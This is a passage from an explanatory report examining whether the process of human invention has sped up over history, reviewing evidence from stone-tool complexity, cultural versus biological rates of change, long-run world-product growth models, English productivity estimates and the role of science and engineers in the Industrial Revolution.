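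The typical sequence also became longer, which sample size cannot easily explain. The median rose from five steps before about 770,000 years ago to ten between then and the end of the last ice age. But archaeologists tend to write about the most elaborate tools at a site, which may exaggerate complexity most in periods with more elaborate tools to choose from. The evidence that sequences became longer is therefore stronger than the evidence for when or how sharply they did.

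### Teaching, language and changes in the brain

A long sequence is evidence that people learned from one another, but it does not show how. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues that people could have worked out the simplest techniques alone. Later tools are much harder to make. Paige cites an estimate that a modern learner would need over a hundred hours of practice, along with spoken instruction, to make hand axes like those made about 500,000 years ago at Boxgrove in England. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people could not have learned to make such tools, or to fix stone points to wooden handles, by simple observation. This makes some form of teaching likely, but a teacher can demonstrate a grip or correct an angle without grammar, and ancient learners could have watched experts throughout childhood.

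The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that complex toolmaking may have required language, or that the two may have evolved together. He added that ropes, nets and wooden structures might have become complex earlier without leaving a trace. The date of language is too uncertain to test either idea about its link to toolmaking. *Exploring the Psychological Basis for Transitions in the Archaeological Record* (Gabora and Smith, 2019) reports that many researchers date gestures and simple vocal communication to as early as 1.7 million years ago, but fully grammatical language only to after about 100,000 years ago. Almost any rise in tool complexity could be matched with some stage in that range.

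In *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution*, Gabora and Smith (2018) propose that early humans gained a more detailed memory over two million years ago, so one idea could remind them of another. Much later, they suggest, people became able to switch between focused and free-ranging thought. In their computer simulations, both abilities improved the ideas that spread through a group. These would be changes in the process of invention, but Gabora and Smith call their account speculative, and neither change falls near 600,000 years ago.

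In the toolmaking sequences that Paige compared, Neanderthals used 9 to 13 steps and modern humans before the end of the ice age used 7 to 15, with almost the same median. Whatever made such tools possible was therefore probably already present in a common ancestor of the two.

Paige also favours the idea that difficult techniques gave an advantage to larger brains and longer childhoods, which then made still harder techniques possible. If he is right, culture did change the brain, which Yudkowsky called the protected level, but it took hundreds of thousands of years. The brain could still count as fixed during the roughly 10,000 years since farming began.

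### Artefacts and animals on one scale

Comparing the speed of cultural and biological change is another way to test whether culture began a faster epoch. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 in wild and fossil animals. The artefact rates came mostly from North America and covered traits such as the width of stone points, the thickness of pots and the length of houses. Perreault expressed both sets of rates in darwins, the unit of proportional change that Gingerich used for fossils.

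Both animals and artefacts seem to change faster when measured over shorter intervals, so Perreault fitted a line relating rate to interval for each and compared the lines at the same interval. A typical animal measurement changed by about 1.4% over one year and 6% over 1,000 years, while a typical artefact measurement changed by 2.2% and 42%. On these lines, total change grows roughly as the interval to the power 0.4 for artefacts and 0.2 for animals. Artefacts therefore change about 1.5 times as fast as animals over a year but almost six times as fast over a millennium.

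Lambert, Leroi and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2020. Inside Science reports that they compared changes in a dozen animals, including Darwin's finches, with changes in American hit songs, novels, articles in a medical journal and cars. Overall, the cultural products changed no faster than the animals. They too found that rates fell as intervals lengthened, according to ZME Science, and about a quarter of the cultural traits tended to return to an average. Each cultural series covered only about 50 years, so the study did not mix decades with millennia as Perreault's data did.

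The two results conflict less than they seem to, because culture can change faster than the typical animal population but no faster than the quickest ones. Over 50 years, Perreault's lines imply that artefacts change only about three times as fast as animals. His animal rates came from a broad sample, whereas the animals in the 2020 study represented the "upper limits" of the pace of biological evolution, according to Scientific American. The studies also measured different traits, and the topics of novels need not change at the same speed as the width of a stone point.

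Neither study measured improvement. A fashion for longer arrowheads counts as change whether or not they work better, and a measurement of a car's size does not show how the car came to exist. The studies therefore do not directly test how fast culture finds new designs. Perreault also warns that change could appear faster in recent periods of the archaeological record because it is measured over shorter intervals.

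### Bursts without a change in the process

Archaeologists have often explained bursts of new tools by a change in the brain or the climate. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, show that neither is necessary, using a model they first published in 2015. In the model, people invent things in three ways:

1. Occasionally someone makes a "lucky leap", an invention that does not depend on earlier ones.
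2. Each leap makes a set of related tools useful, and people soon invent these too.
3. People can combine a new leap with an existing tool, and some of the combinations are useful.

Suppose that leaps occur at a steady average rate, that each brings ten related tools, and that any two leaps have an even chance of making a useful combination. After ten leaps there are about 130 tools: the 10 leaps, 100 related tools and 22 or 23 combinations. After 100 leaps there are nearly 3,600, of which about 2,500 are combinations. The record would contain long quiet periods and sudden bursts that grow larger over time, even though the number of people and their way of inventing stayed the same.

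This is an example of claim (b). Once combinations make up most of the stock, the stock grows as the square of time, as in the earlier worked example with a feedback exponent φ of 1/2.

The model also allows for forgetting, which the basic equation leaves out. People lose some tools, and when they lose a leap, they also lose everything that depends on it. The stock of tools eventually levels off where losses balance inventions, so a long plateau can occur even while people keep inventing at a constant rate. The earliest toolmakers do not seem to have forgotten their craft altogether. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the African record long enough to suggest that they did. But these toolmakers could have kept the basic skill while repeatedly losing improvements to it.

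Kolodny and colleagues think lucky leaps explain small bursts better than the greatest upheavals of the Stone Age. They therefore added to their model rare innovations that change the conditions for invention. Some, such as farming, increase the population, and others, such as writing, slow the loss of knowledge. Each raises the plateau, and the stock then grows quickly until it reaches the new level.

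A smooth record doesn't prove that the process of innovation stayed the same. These rare innovations produced clear steps in one simulation but fairly smooth growth in another with identical settings, because they happened to come closer together in the second.

### Farming came first

People in the Near East were growing domesticated cereals by about 10,000 years ago. The earliest known writing, from the cities of southern Mesopotamia, is only about 5,300 years old. Farming also came thousands of years before writing in China and Mexico. In the Andes, farming supported large states that kept records on knotted strings but had no writing in the usual sense. Writing therefore did not cause farming, a point Hanson made against the ranking he attributed to Yudkowsky. The order also fits Yudkowsky's reply that farming fed cities, where people invented writing.

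Language came before farming, probably by at least tens of thousands of years. Farming began separately in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. A warmer, steadier climate is a likely reason for that timing, and explaining it does not require a new way of inventing.

Farming affected invention most clearly by multiplying the number of people, which raises effort, N. In the model of Kolodny and colleagues, a larger population makes more inventions and is also less likely to forget them. Leaving combinations aside, doubling the population quadruples the number of tools at the plateau. Taken literally, the model implies that the hundredfold increase in population that Yudkowsky imagined would produce 10,000 times as many tools. It is therefore more useful for explaining how population can matter than for estimating the size of the effect. Evidence from real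 societies is also mixed on whether larger populations have more tools.

Farming may also have improved the process rate. Paige suggests that farming societies could support specialists and apprentices, who preserved difficult techniques. In Hawaii, specialists made stone adzes that few modern toolmakers can reproduce. But the longest sequence in his data comes from Sujala in far northern Finland, where people made blades about 10,000 years ago, long before farming reached the region. Farming was evidently not necessary for very complex stone tools, though it may have helped more people specialise in other crafts.

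Separating effort from process rate would require comparing the number of inventions per person before and after farming, at a similar stock of earlier results. Stone tools alone are not enough for this comparison, because a count of stone-working steps leaves out the pottery styles, buildings and irrigation methods that farmers also invented. On present evidence, the larger population is enough to explain much of the increase in invention after farming, though a better process may also have contributed.

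### What writing changed

Writing has a stronger claim to be a meta-level innovation, because it changed how people keep their results. Unlike a spoken tradition, a clay tablet can still be read after centuries in which nobody remembered what it said. At first, however, people hardly used writing to preserve inventions. Most of the earliest Mesopotamian tablets are accounts of grain, animals, beer and labour, and most of the rest are word lists for training scribes. The accounts helped officials run larger institutions, which could support more specialists, but potters and smiths still learned their trades from other potters and smiths.

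Writing was also easier to lose than farming because few people could read. Kolodny and colleagues point out that a society would notice the loss of a food source within a generation, while the loss of writing would harm it slowly. In Greece, people stopped writing after the palaces fell around 1200 BC and did not start again for about four centuries, but they farmed throughout.

Writing eventually made possible some kinds of discovery that people could hardly have made from memory. Babylonian scribes kept dated records of eclipses and planetary positions for hundreds of years. In the second century AD, the astronomer Ptolemy used a Babylonian record of an eclipse in 721 BC to help work out the Moon's motion. Such old records are useful because an error too small to notice in one lifetime becomes obvious over eight centuries. By 721 BC, people in Mesopotamia had already been writing for about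 2,500 years.

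## Long records of economic output and technical performance

Stone tools and astronomical records cover only small parts of technology. To track technology as a whole, economists use world product, the value of all goods and services that people produce in a year. It reflects every kind of useful invention, but it also rises when there are more people, more machines or more cultivated land.

Researchers have described the long-run record in three ways. In the first, growth held at a few steady percentage rates, with large changes between them. In the second, growth sped up throughout history according to a single rule. In the third, productivity rises by the same amount each period, and that amount has changed only a few times. The second description does not require any change in how people invent, while the other two allow for one.

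### Three modes of growth

Hanson worked out his view of history a decade before his debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, started from estimates of world product by the economist Brad De Long and replaced the oldest population figures. This gave him 54 data points covering two million years. He fitted them with growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant percentage rate. The revised version of May 2000 gives these figures:

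| Mode | Time for world product to double | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Each mode is more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. In the model, a new mode can begin long before the economy's overall growth noticeably speeds up. For example, if an old sector is worth 1,000 and doubles every 900 years, while a new one is worth 1 and doubles every 15 years, the whole economy at first grows by less than 0.1% a year. After 150 years the two sectors are almost the same size, and the economy grows by more than 2% a year, although neither sector's own growth rate has changed.

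Hanson's preferred version also estimates how abruptly one mode replaced another. Farming displaced hunting quickly, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry took over from farming gradually, perhaps because the two improved each other.

He then estimated that if the next change resembled the earlier ones, world product would double every one to two weeks, and the change could come within a century. This forecast is extrapolated from a sample of two or three past speed-ups, and it depends on the version of the model. In a simpler version, where the modes add up, the next doubling time could be from 18 days to four years. That version also needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson found this mode hard to interpret.

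In the nearer term, the preferred version of the model predicted that world product would double about every 13 years between 2000 and 2020. By the usual figures, the doubling time was 19 years. De Long's series includes an allowance for better and more varied goods, which would shorten the doubling time to about 16 years, still longer than the model predicted.

The three-mode model fits the old data well, with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a single curve that rises to infinity. But one would expect the three-mode model to fit better, because it has eight adjustable parameters and the curve has only two or three.

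### One rule for the whole of history

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which growth speeds up by itself, because more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people.

Suppose that land is fixed and that output is A√P, where A is the level of technology and P is population. Output per person is then A/√P. If people have children until they are back at subsistence, this ratio stays constant, so P must rise in proportion to A². Population therefore grows at twice the percentage rate of technology. Now suppose that everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea and that others can copy it freely, so that the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to P. The growth rate of population is then also proportional to P:

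(dP/dt)/P = cP

The solution is P = 1/(c(T − t)), which becomes infinite at time T. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

In the report's equation, the process rate r stays constant, while effort N grows because results support more searchers. This added effort can speed up growth even if earlier results make new ones harder to find. If P is proportional to A², growth speeds up whenever the feedback exponent φ is above −1.

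Kremer found some support in regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, the largest of these regions, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. But there are only a few such regions, and they also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

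A more general version makes the growth rate proportional to population, or world product, raised to a power B. B measures how strongly growth depends on size, and if it is above zero, the modeled quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and got a date of Friday, 13 November 2026.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) adds to this rule random shocks that raise or lower world product at every moment. Because growth depends on size, a century of good or bad luck speeds up or delays later growth. The model therefore gives a range of probable histories instead of a single curve.

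His preferred fit uses 35 observations since 10,000 BC and gives a B of 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. In simulations that start from 10,000 BC, recorded world product mostly stays near the middle of the simulated range, and a statistical test rejects a constant growth rate. For population alone, B is 0.56, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.1 under the simple assumptions above. Nearly all the acceleration would then come from growing effort, and very little from earlier results making later ones easier.

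The model's large errors come in two runs. Growth was faster than the model predicts in 1820, 1870 and 1913, at the height of industrialisation. Since 1960, growth has fallen further below the prediction at each successive observation. A single rule with independent shocks should not produce such runs.

In the model, starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not take this literally, because physical limits would intervene. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that production depletes, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

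The end date is also unstable. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data pushed it to 2047. The date moved later almost as fast as time passed, which is a sign that the rule no longer holds.

The rule also doesn't fit all of prehistory well. When he extended the data back to a million years ago, the fitted model gave humanity a 98% chance of never taking off. He prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because language may have changed how growth worked. That is sensible, but it means giving up the claim that one rule describes all of human history.

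### How much of the early record is guesswork

For most dates before 1500, the published figures for world product are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person, because nobody measured world product or anything close to it. Roodman sets this income at $400 up to 10,000 BC and, for most later dates before 1500, assumes that it rose and fell with population.

The population figures are not much better. Published estimates seldom differ by more than 30%, but that is because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Roodman also found what seems to be an arithmetical error in one of the two early estimates that Hanson used. The source multiplies an inhabited area by a population density and reports half a million people, although the product is 9.65 million. Hanson's other early estimate, of about ten thousand people two million years ago, comes from genetic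 evidence, which indicates how many people left descendants rather than how many were alive.

The economic historian Timothy Guinnane raised a general objection to long-run population estimates in a 2021 paper, *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*. Most countries had no census before the nineteenth century. The most widely used source, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, gives little evidence for many of its numbers, and later databases repeat them. Kremer and Roodman rely on this atlas for the period after 10,000 BC.

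Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, applied the objection to growth models in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the figures from before about 1500 are too unreliable to show a gradual acceleration. The remaining figures show a large increase in growth over the last few centuries, which a separate industrial transition explains as well as a continuous rule does.

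To test the effect of errors, Roodman changed the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7 and later ones by less, and the median end date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But in each test he moved all the figures in the same direction, so the tests would not reveal errors in when growth happened, which matter more here.

Even if one accepts his series, it shows less continuous acceleration than the fitted curve suggests. These are the average doubling times it implies:

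| Period | Time for world product to double |
|---|---|
| 1 million to 10,000 BC | about 200,000 years |
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | about 15,000 years |
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | about 950 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | about 830 years |
| 1500 to 1820 | about 220 years |
| 1820 to 1950 | about 46 years |
| 1950 to 2019 | about 18 years |

World product was typically more than ten times as large in AD 1 to 1500 as in the preceding 5,000 years. With a B of 0.55, it should have grown nearly four times as fast, but it grew only slightly faster. This looks more like Hanson's farming mode than like continuous acceleration. But the comparison is fragile, because doubling times varied a lot within these periods. World product took about 550 years to double in the last millennium BC, but would have taken 1,600 years at the growth rate of the first millennium AD.

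World population must have grown much more slowly for most of the past than it did between 1700 and 1820, and this conclusion does not depend on estimates of ancient populations. Between those years, population grew by about 0.46% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, only two people would have been alive in about 2600 BC, when Egyptians were building pyramids.

Hanson's contrast between a slow past and a fast present therefore still holds without the early data, but his doubling times for hunting and farming become much less certain, as does the sharpness of the change between them. The continuous rule is weakened more, because its main appeal was that it fitted many thousands of years. The remaining data fit it for the few centuries before 1960, when growth increased with the size of the economy, but not for the decades since.

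### Equal steps and rare breaks

The third description avoids most of these problems by using better data from a shorter period. It also uses a measure closer to invention, total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and machinery combined. This measure leaves out growth that comes only from having more workers or machines, but it still includes everything else that affects output, including better management, more trade and measurement errors.

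Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity grows by a constant amount, rather than by a constant percentage as economists usually assume. If US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was growth of 2.5% in 1947 but only 1.25% forty years later, when productivity had doubled. Economists who expect a constant percentage see this as a puzzling slowdown, but Philippon does not. Output per hour can still rise by growing amounts, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to give each worker more machinery.

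*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compared the two descriptions on US data from 1890 to 2022. Both models allowed the underlying trend to drift. For each year, each model made a ten-year forecast from the productivity figures available at the time, giving a probability to every possible outcome. A model scored well if it gave a high probability to what then happened. The comparison began with 90% of the weight on percentage growth and shifted it as the scores accumulated.

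Before about 1960, the scores did not clearly favor either model. By the 1980s, the model in which productivity grows by equal steps had almost all the weight, and it kept it except for a short dip in the 2000s. Its ten-year forecasts had a typical error of 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the percentage-growth model, on a scale where productivity in 1890 is 1. The result held when Jones and colleagues allowed the trend to change abruptly at unknown dates, and when they allowed more of these changes in the percentage-growth model than in the equal-steps model.

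The additive model, in which productivity rises by equal amounts rather than equal percentages, forecasts better than the exponential model in 22 of 23 countries. Outside that group, Taiwan is the clearest example of additive growth, since its productivity rose in nearly a straight line during what economists call its growth miracle. China's record is ambiguous because its growth changed so much around 1980. Ten-year forecasts by professional economists in the United States also fit the additive model better, even though the exponential model is standard in textbooks.

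If effort and the process rate are constant, growth by a constant percentage corresponds to a φ of 1 in the report's equation, and growth in equal steps to a φ of 0. The test is therefore evidence against strong feedback from earlier results, but not against all feedback. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a curve that bends upwards more gently. Research effort has also grown greatly since 1890, so equal steps do not show that each researcher achieved as much as before.

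To look further back, Philippon combined estimates of productivity based on British income per head before 1930 with US productivity after 1930. With the 1930 level set to 1, the annual increase in productivity was about zero before 1650, 0.001 until 1830, 0.005 until 1930 and 0.042 since then. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022), an earlier version of the paper, dated the first break only to between 1650 and 1700.

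The ninefold increase in 1930 comes partly from joining the series, because the country and the measure both change then. In the US data alone, the step grew about 3.5-fold, from around 0.02 to around 0.07 on the 1890 scale. In a formal test, that break falls in 1933 and is the only one detected in the US data since 1890.

A sudden break in a growth trend can be hard to distinguish from a smooth curve. Jones and colleagues tested the US productivity data for 1909 to 1949 from the economist Robert Solow's 1957 paper. They could not tell whether productivity had grown by equal steps or by a constant percentage, because a single increase in the step size around 1930 looks much like an upward curve. Their test became decisive only with several decades of data after the break.

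Philippon suggests that, across the whole record, the annual step in productivity has at most a 1% chance of changing in any year, and that the new step depends on how productive the economy already is. This comes closer to Yudkowsky's claims (a), (c) and (d) than either of the other descriptions, since long steady periods alternate with a few lasting speed-ups. But it conflicts with claim (b), because productivity does not accelerate within a period, and nearly all the acceleration comes from the breaks between periods.

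### When English productivity began to grow

The breaks of 1650 and 1830 depend on income per head, which is a poor guide to productivity in a farming society. When plague killed many people, the survivors had more land each and earned more, even without new inventions.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separated the two effects for England from 1250 to 1870. In the simplest form of their method,

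log wage = constant + log productivity − α · log population.

The parameter α measures how much a larger population lowers wages when land is limited. Its estimated value of 0.70 comes from comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, because the Black Death of 1348 suddenly reduced the population for reasons unrelated to wages or technology. At that value, halving the population raises wages by about 62% with no change in productivity. Any change in wages that population cannot explain is counted as a change in productivity.

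England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had hardly changed. After that, wages and population rose together, which required higher productivity.

In a statistical model of the whole period, productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The version that Bouscasse and colleagues published in 2025 keeps 1600 as the starting date, which is the most likely date but not certain. In the simplest form of the model, there is a 60% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680.

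This is about fifty years before Philippon's first break, and population probably explains the difference. England's population grew by more than a quarter between 1600 and 1650, which would have held income per head down even as productivity rose. It then stopped growing for half a century, and the gains became visible in incomes.

Other historians working from English records have reached very different results. An earlier series by Gregory Clark implied that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850, and they trace part of the disagreement to an error in the better-known version of Clark's series. Stephen Broadberry and others found slow growth in income per head from as early as 1270. Historians disagree this much even though England's records are among the best in the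 world, so a figure for the whole world in 3000 BC is weak evidence.

### Sudden jumps in single technologies

Averages over a whole economy can hide abrupt progress in one field. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published a search for such cases in nearly 40 technical trends, including the height of buildings, the length of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The group measured each advance in years of progress at the earlier rate, and found ten clear jumps equal to more than a century of progress.

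The ten had several kinds of cause:

- Someone built a much larger version of a familiar thing. Examples are the pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858, the German gun that shelled Paris in 1918, and the George Washington Bridge of 1931, which nearly doubled the record span.
- A technology that had been improving over short distances became able to cross the Atlantic. The telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 replaced letters carried by ship. The first non-stop flight in 1919 and the first intercontinental missile in 1957 caused similar jumps in the speed of crossing.
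- Scientists found a new physical effect or material. Nuclear weapons in 1945 released far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive. A new ceramic in 1987 conducted electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials.

All ten are object-level innovations, so even a jump equal to a century of progress is poor evidence that the process of innovation changed. Most of these jumps were also single gains. Doubling the length of a bridge, for example, does not make the next bridge twice as easy to improve, whereas claim (d) is about a lasting increase in pace.

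Jumps may be less common than ten in so few trends would suggest, because the researchers included many trends in which someone had already suspected a jump. Whether a jump appears also depends on what is measured. Telegraphs had been spreading on land for years before 1858, so a chart of telegraph technology would have shown steadier progress than a chart of how fast news crossed the ocean.

### Energy, land and working days

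The English estimates show how much the meaning of a break depends on what else the model includes. Bouscasse and colleagues ran several versions on nearly the same data:

| What the model allows for | Productivity growth per decade, 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Population and wages | 4% | 19% |
| Also investment in buildings and machines | 3% | 16% |
| Also the falling importance of land | 2% | 5% |
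| Also changes in the number of days worked | 3% | 6% |

The Industrial Revolution is a huge acceleration in productivity in the first version but a modest one in the third, because most of the extra output there comes from escaping a shortage of land. Before steam power, most energy came from animals, human muscle and firewood, which, unlike coal, all need fields or forests. England and Wales used about 11 times as much energy in 1850 as in 1700, and 92% of the 1850 total came from coal. The steam engine was an important invention, but one product that removes a bottleneck can raise output sharply while people go on inventing as they did before.

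By one estimate, the English worked many more days a year in the eighteenth century than in the period after the Black Death. That would raise income per head even if each day's work produced no more. Philippon notes that his British series does not include hours worked, so part of the break he finds in 1650 could reflect longer working hours.

Institutions are another possible cause. Productivity as measured in these studies reflects trade, property rights and the freedom to change employer, as well as technology. Bouscasse and colleagues list the decline of feudalism, the spread of printing and the growth of overseas trade among the candidates for the change around 1600. Printing changed how people kept and shared discoveries, so it would count as a meta-level innovation, while better property rights might only have encouraged farmers to use methods they already knew.

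Even if more output comes from more invention, invention may have increased because there were more inventors, as in Kremer's model. World product and total factor productivity do not measure how many people were looking for improvements or how much time they spent looking.

The date of a break may also be a poor guide to when the inventions behind it were made. Inventors had developed electric power and the internal combustion engine decades before US productivity began to rise faster around 1930. Historians attribute much of that rise to factories using these inventions on a large scale and to the many improvements that followed.

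## Did science and organised research change how invention works?

We cannot tell from output and productivity figures whether people began to invent in a new way, so historians and economists have also studied what inventors knew, who taught them and how much each achieved. Scientific theory seems to have contributed little to the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. There is better evidence that specialised training and open publication made people more productive. It is much harder to tell whether the process has changed since then, although steady progress has required more and more researchers.

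### What the parts of science do

"Science" covers several practices that began at different times. A practice changes the process of innovation if it alters how new ideas arise, how people keep them or how they sort good ones from bad. This is the same test used earlier for biological transitions.

| Practice | How ideas arise | How people keep them | How people sort them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | surprises suggest new questions | little effect | separates a cause from a coincidence |
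| Precise measurement | little effect | others can repeat the result exactly | reveals small improvements |
| Open publication | gives each inventor more to build on | results outlive their discoverer | strangers can check a claim |
| Societies and journals | people from different fields meet | results collect in a known place | members criticise one another's work |
| Trained engineers | carry methods from one industry to another | teach rules as well as examples | calculate before they build |
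| Industrial laboratory | staff produce candidates on purpose | records and staff stay together | tests candidates in large numbers |

In the 1750s the engineer John Smeaton built a model water wheel and changed one thing at a time, such as the flow of water, while measuring how much weight the wheel could lift. Earlier writers had disagreed about whether a wheel worked better when water fell on it from above or pushed it from below. Smeaton found that the same amount of water did about twice as much work when it fell from above.

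Measurement also lets small gains accumulate. A mill owner who can judge output only to within 10% will not notice a change that adds 2%, and may well abandon it. An owner who can measure to within 1% will keep it, and ten such changes raise output by 22%.

Inventors still used trial and error in industrial laboratories, which spread from the German chemical industry in the late nineteenth century. Before the First World War, chemists at the firm BASF wanted a catalyst for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. They knew from theory which temperatures and pressures might work but not which catalyst to use, so they tested thousands of candidates.

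### Knowing why a technique works

The economic historian Joel Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his account of how science and invention came to support each other. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (Nobel Prize, 2025) explains his account using two kinds of knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, as in a recipe or a technical drawing. Propositional knowledge describes regularities in nature and explains why the recipe works.

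Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen had mostly practical knowledge and scholars had mostly theoretical knowledge, and the two groups had little contact. Europeans adopted heavy ploughs, windmills and the printing press, but none of these led to continuing improvements. People who did not know why a technique worked could not tell which changes to it were promising, and some spent years on impossible projects such as perpetual motion machines.

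In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scientists began to insist on exact measurement, controlled experiments and results that others could reproduce. Theory and practice then started to influence each other. Knowledge of air pressure and vacuums helped engineers improve the steam engine, and steelmakers benefited from learning how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron.

An explanation can also persuade other people to adopt a technique. The nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died after childbirth when doctors washed their hands. Doctors might have followed his advice sooner if he could have shown that washing killed dangerous bacteria.

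Mokyr's account could describe two different changes in the equation dA/dt = r · N · A^φ. If a theory rules out nine in ten of the attempts that would have failed, inventors get more results from the same effort, which is a single rise in the process rate, r. The feedback Mokyr describes is stronger, because people also learn something about nature from each new technique, which improves their search for the next one. If r rises as the square root of the stock of results, A, then a process with a φ of 0 behaves as if φ were 1/2. It used to produce results at a constant rate, and now produces them at an increasing rate. This is one way to understand Yudkowsky's remark that science changed the "exponents" of progress.

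Mokyr does not think theory was enough. Britain also had many artisans who could turn a design into a working machine, and its Parliament gave established interests less power to block new technology. The other half of the prize went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for a model of why firms invest in research even though rivals will eventually overtake them. Their model mainly concerns effort, N.

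Clark (2012), in *Review Essay*, calls Mokyr's explanation "idealist" because it starts from beliefs, and contrasts it with "materialist" explanations. Most of the support for Mokyr's explanation comes from historical cases. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, wrote that nobody had directly tested the feedback.

### Artisans, cotton and water power

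The case against science's role is strongest for cotton, the industry that changed most in the early Industrial Revolution. *Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?* (Ó Gráda, 2016) reviews a book by the historian Margaret Jacob, who argues that British industry led because its entrepreneurs had absorbed applied science. Her main examples are the steam-engine makers Matthew Boulton and James Watt and a few manufacturers who bought steam engines, but Ó Gráda replies that they were not typical.

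The main inventions in cotton spinning came before steam power, and their inventors were mostly artisans. Steam supplied less power than water until about 1830.

| Year | Steam (thousand horsepower) | Water (thousand horsepower) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5 | 70 |
| 1800 | 35 | 120 |
| 1830 | 165 | 165 |
| 1870 | 2,060 | 230 |

Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr compiled a list of 759 less famous inventors who improved existing machines. Fewer than a quarter had any schooling other than an apprenticeship, and only one in seven belonged to a learned society. The differences between trades were large. Before 1800, only 2 of the 124 improvers in textiles became members of the Royal Society, compared with 31 of the 73 instrument makers.

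These figures are weaker evidence against Mokyr's account than they first appear. One in seven is a very large share for eighteenth-century mechanics, since hardly anyone in the general population belonged to such a society. In another list, of about eighty leading inventors, roughly half had some connection with Enlightenment science. But such a connection does not show that science helped them to invent. Ó Gráda notes that manufacturers often joined learned societies to rise socially.

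The societies also reached few people. The Lunar Society of Birmingham, where Boulton and Watt met scientists, had about a dozen members and excluded even the most gifted employees of Boulton and Watt's firm. Manufacturers did not share their methods freely, and open publication was normal in science long before it was normal in industry. The writer Arthur Young, who toured England collecting information about farming and wages, learned less in Birmingham than anywhere else. Industrial spies and emigrants probably spread more useful knowledge than the societies did. Samuel Slater, for example, took British spinning designs to Rhode Island.

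France also counts against the view that science came first, since it was still ahead of Britain in applied science around 1800 but industrialised later. Ó Gráda thinks France lacked Britain's supply of mechanics, many of whom had learned by doing. In England in 1700, more than one young man in four had completed an apprenticeship.

The two sides are close on this point. Mokyr (2021) calls apprenticeship the main source of technical skill in the period. *Bottom-up or top-down?* goes further and calls the choice between scientists and artisans a ["red herring"], because both advanced technology.

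Ó Gráda accepts that science was central to the later nineteenth century, when steam, steel and coal dominated industry. If scientific theory changed how people invent, the change took well over a century to reach most of the economy.

### Specialists instead of a way of thinking

The rise of the engineer is the best evidence for Hanson's view, in *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, that industry owed more to networks of specialists than to scientific thinking. In his 2022 working paper *The Rise of the Engineer*, the economist Walker Hanlon used the occupations recorded in British patents to track who was inventing between 1700 and 1850. Few early patentees called themselves engineers, but the share who did grew quickly during the Industrial Revolution. Engineers patented more inventions per person than other inventors, and across a wider range of technologies.

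Earlier inventors usually improved the tools of their own trade. Engineers designed machines for other people's trades, and could use in a mine what they had learned in a mill. This changed how new designs arose, so it counts as a meta-level innovation even if the engineers knew no physics. But able inventors may have been more likely to become engineers, in which case part of the difference between engineers and other inventors reflects talent rather than the profession.

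Growth may also have created the profession, since a region with five hundred mills can support a specialist in mill machinery and a town with one mill cannot.

### Books, subscribers and a wartime break

Other researchers have looked for evidence of a scientific culture in printed works. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) analysed the language of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. The languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Works that combined science with political economy became more oriented towards progress during the Enlightenment, and works that used industrial language did so from the eighteenth century.

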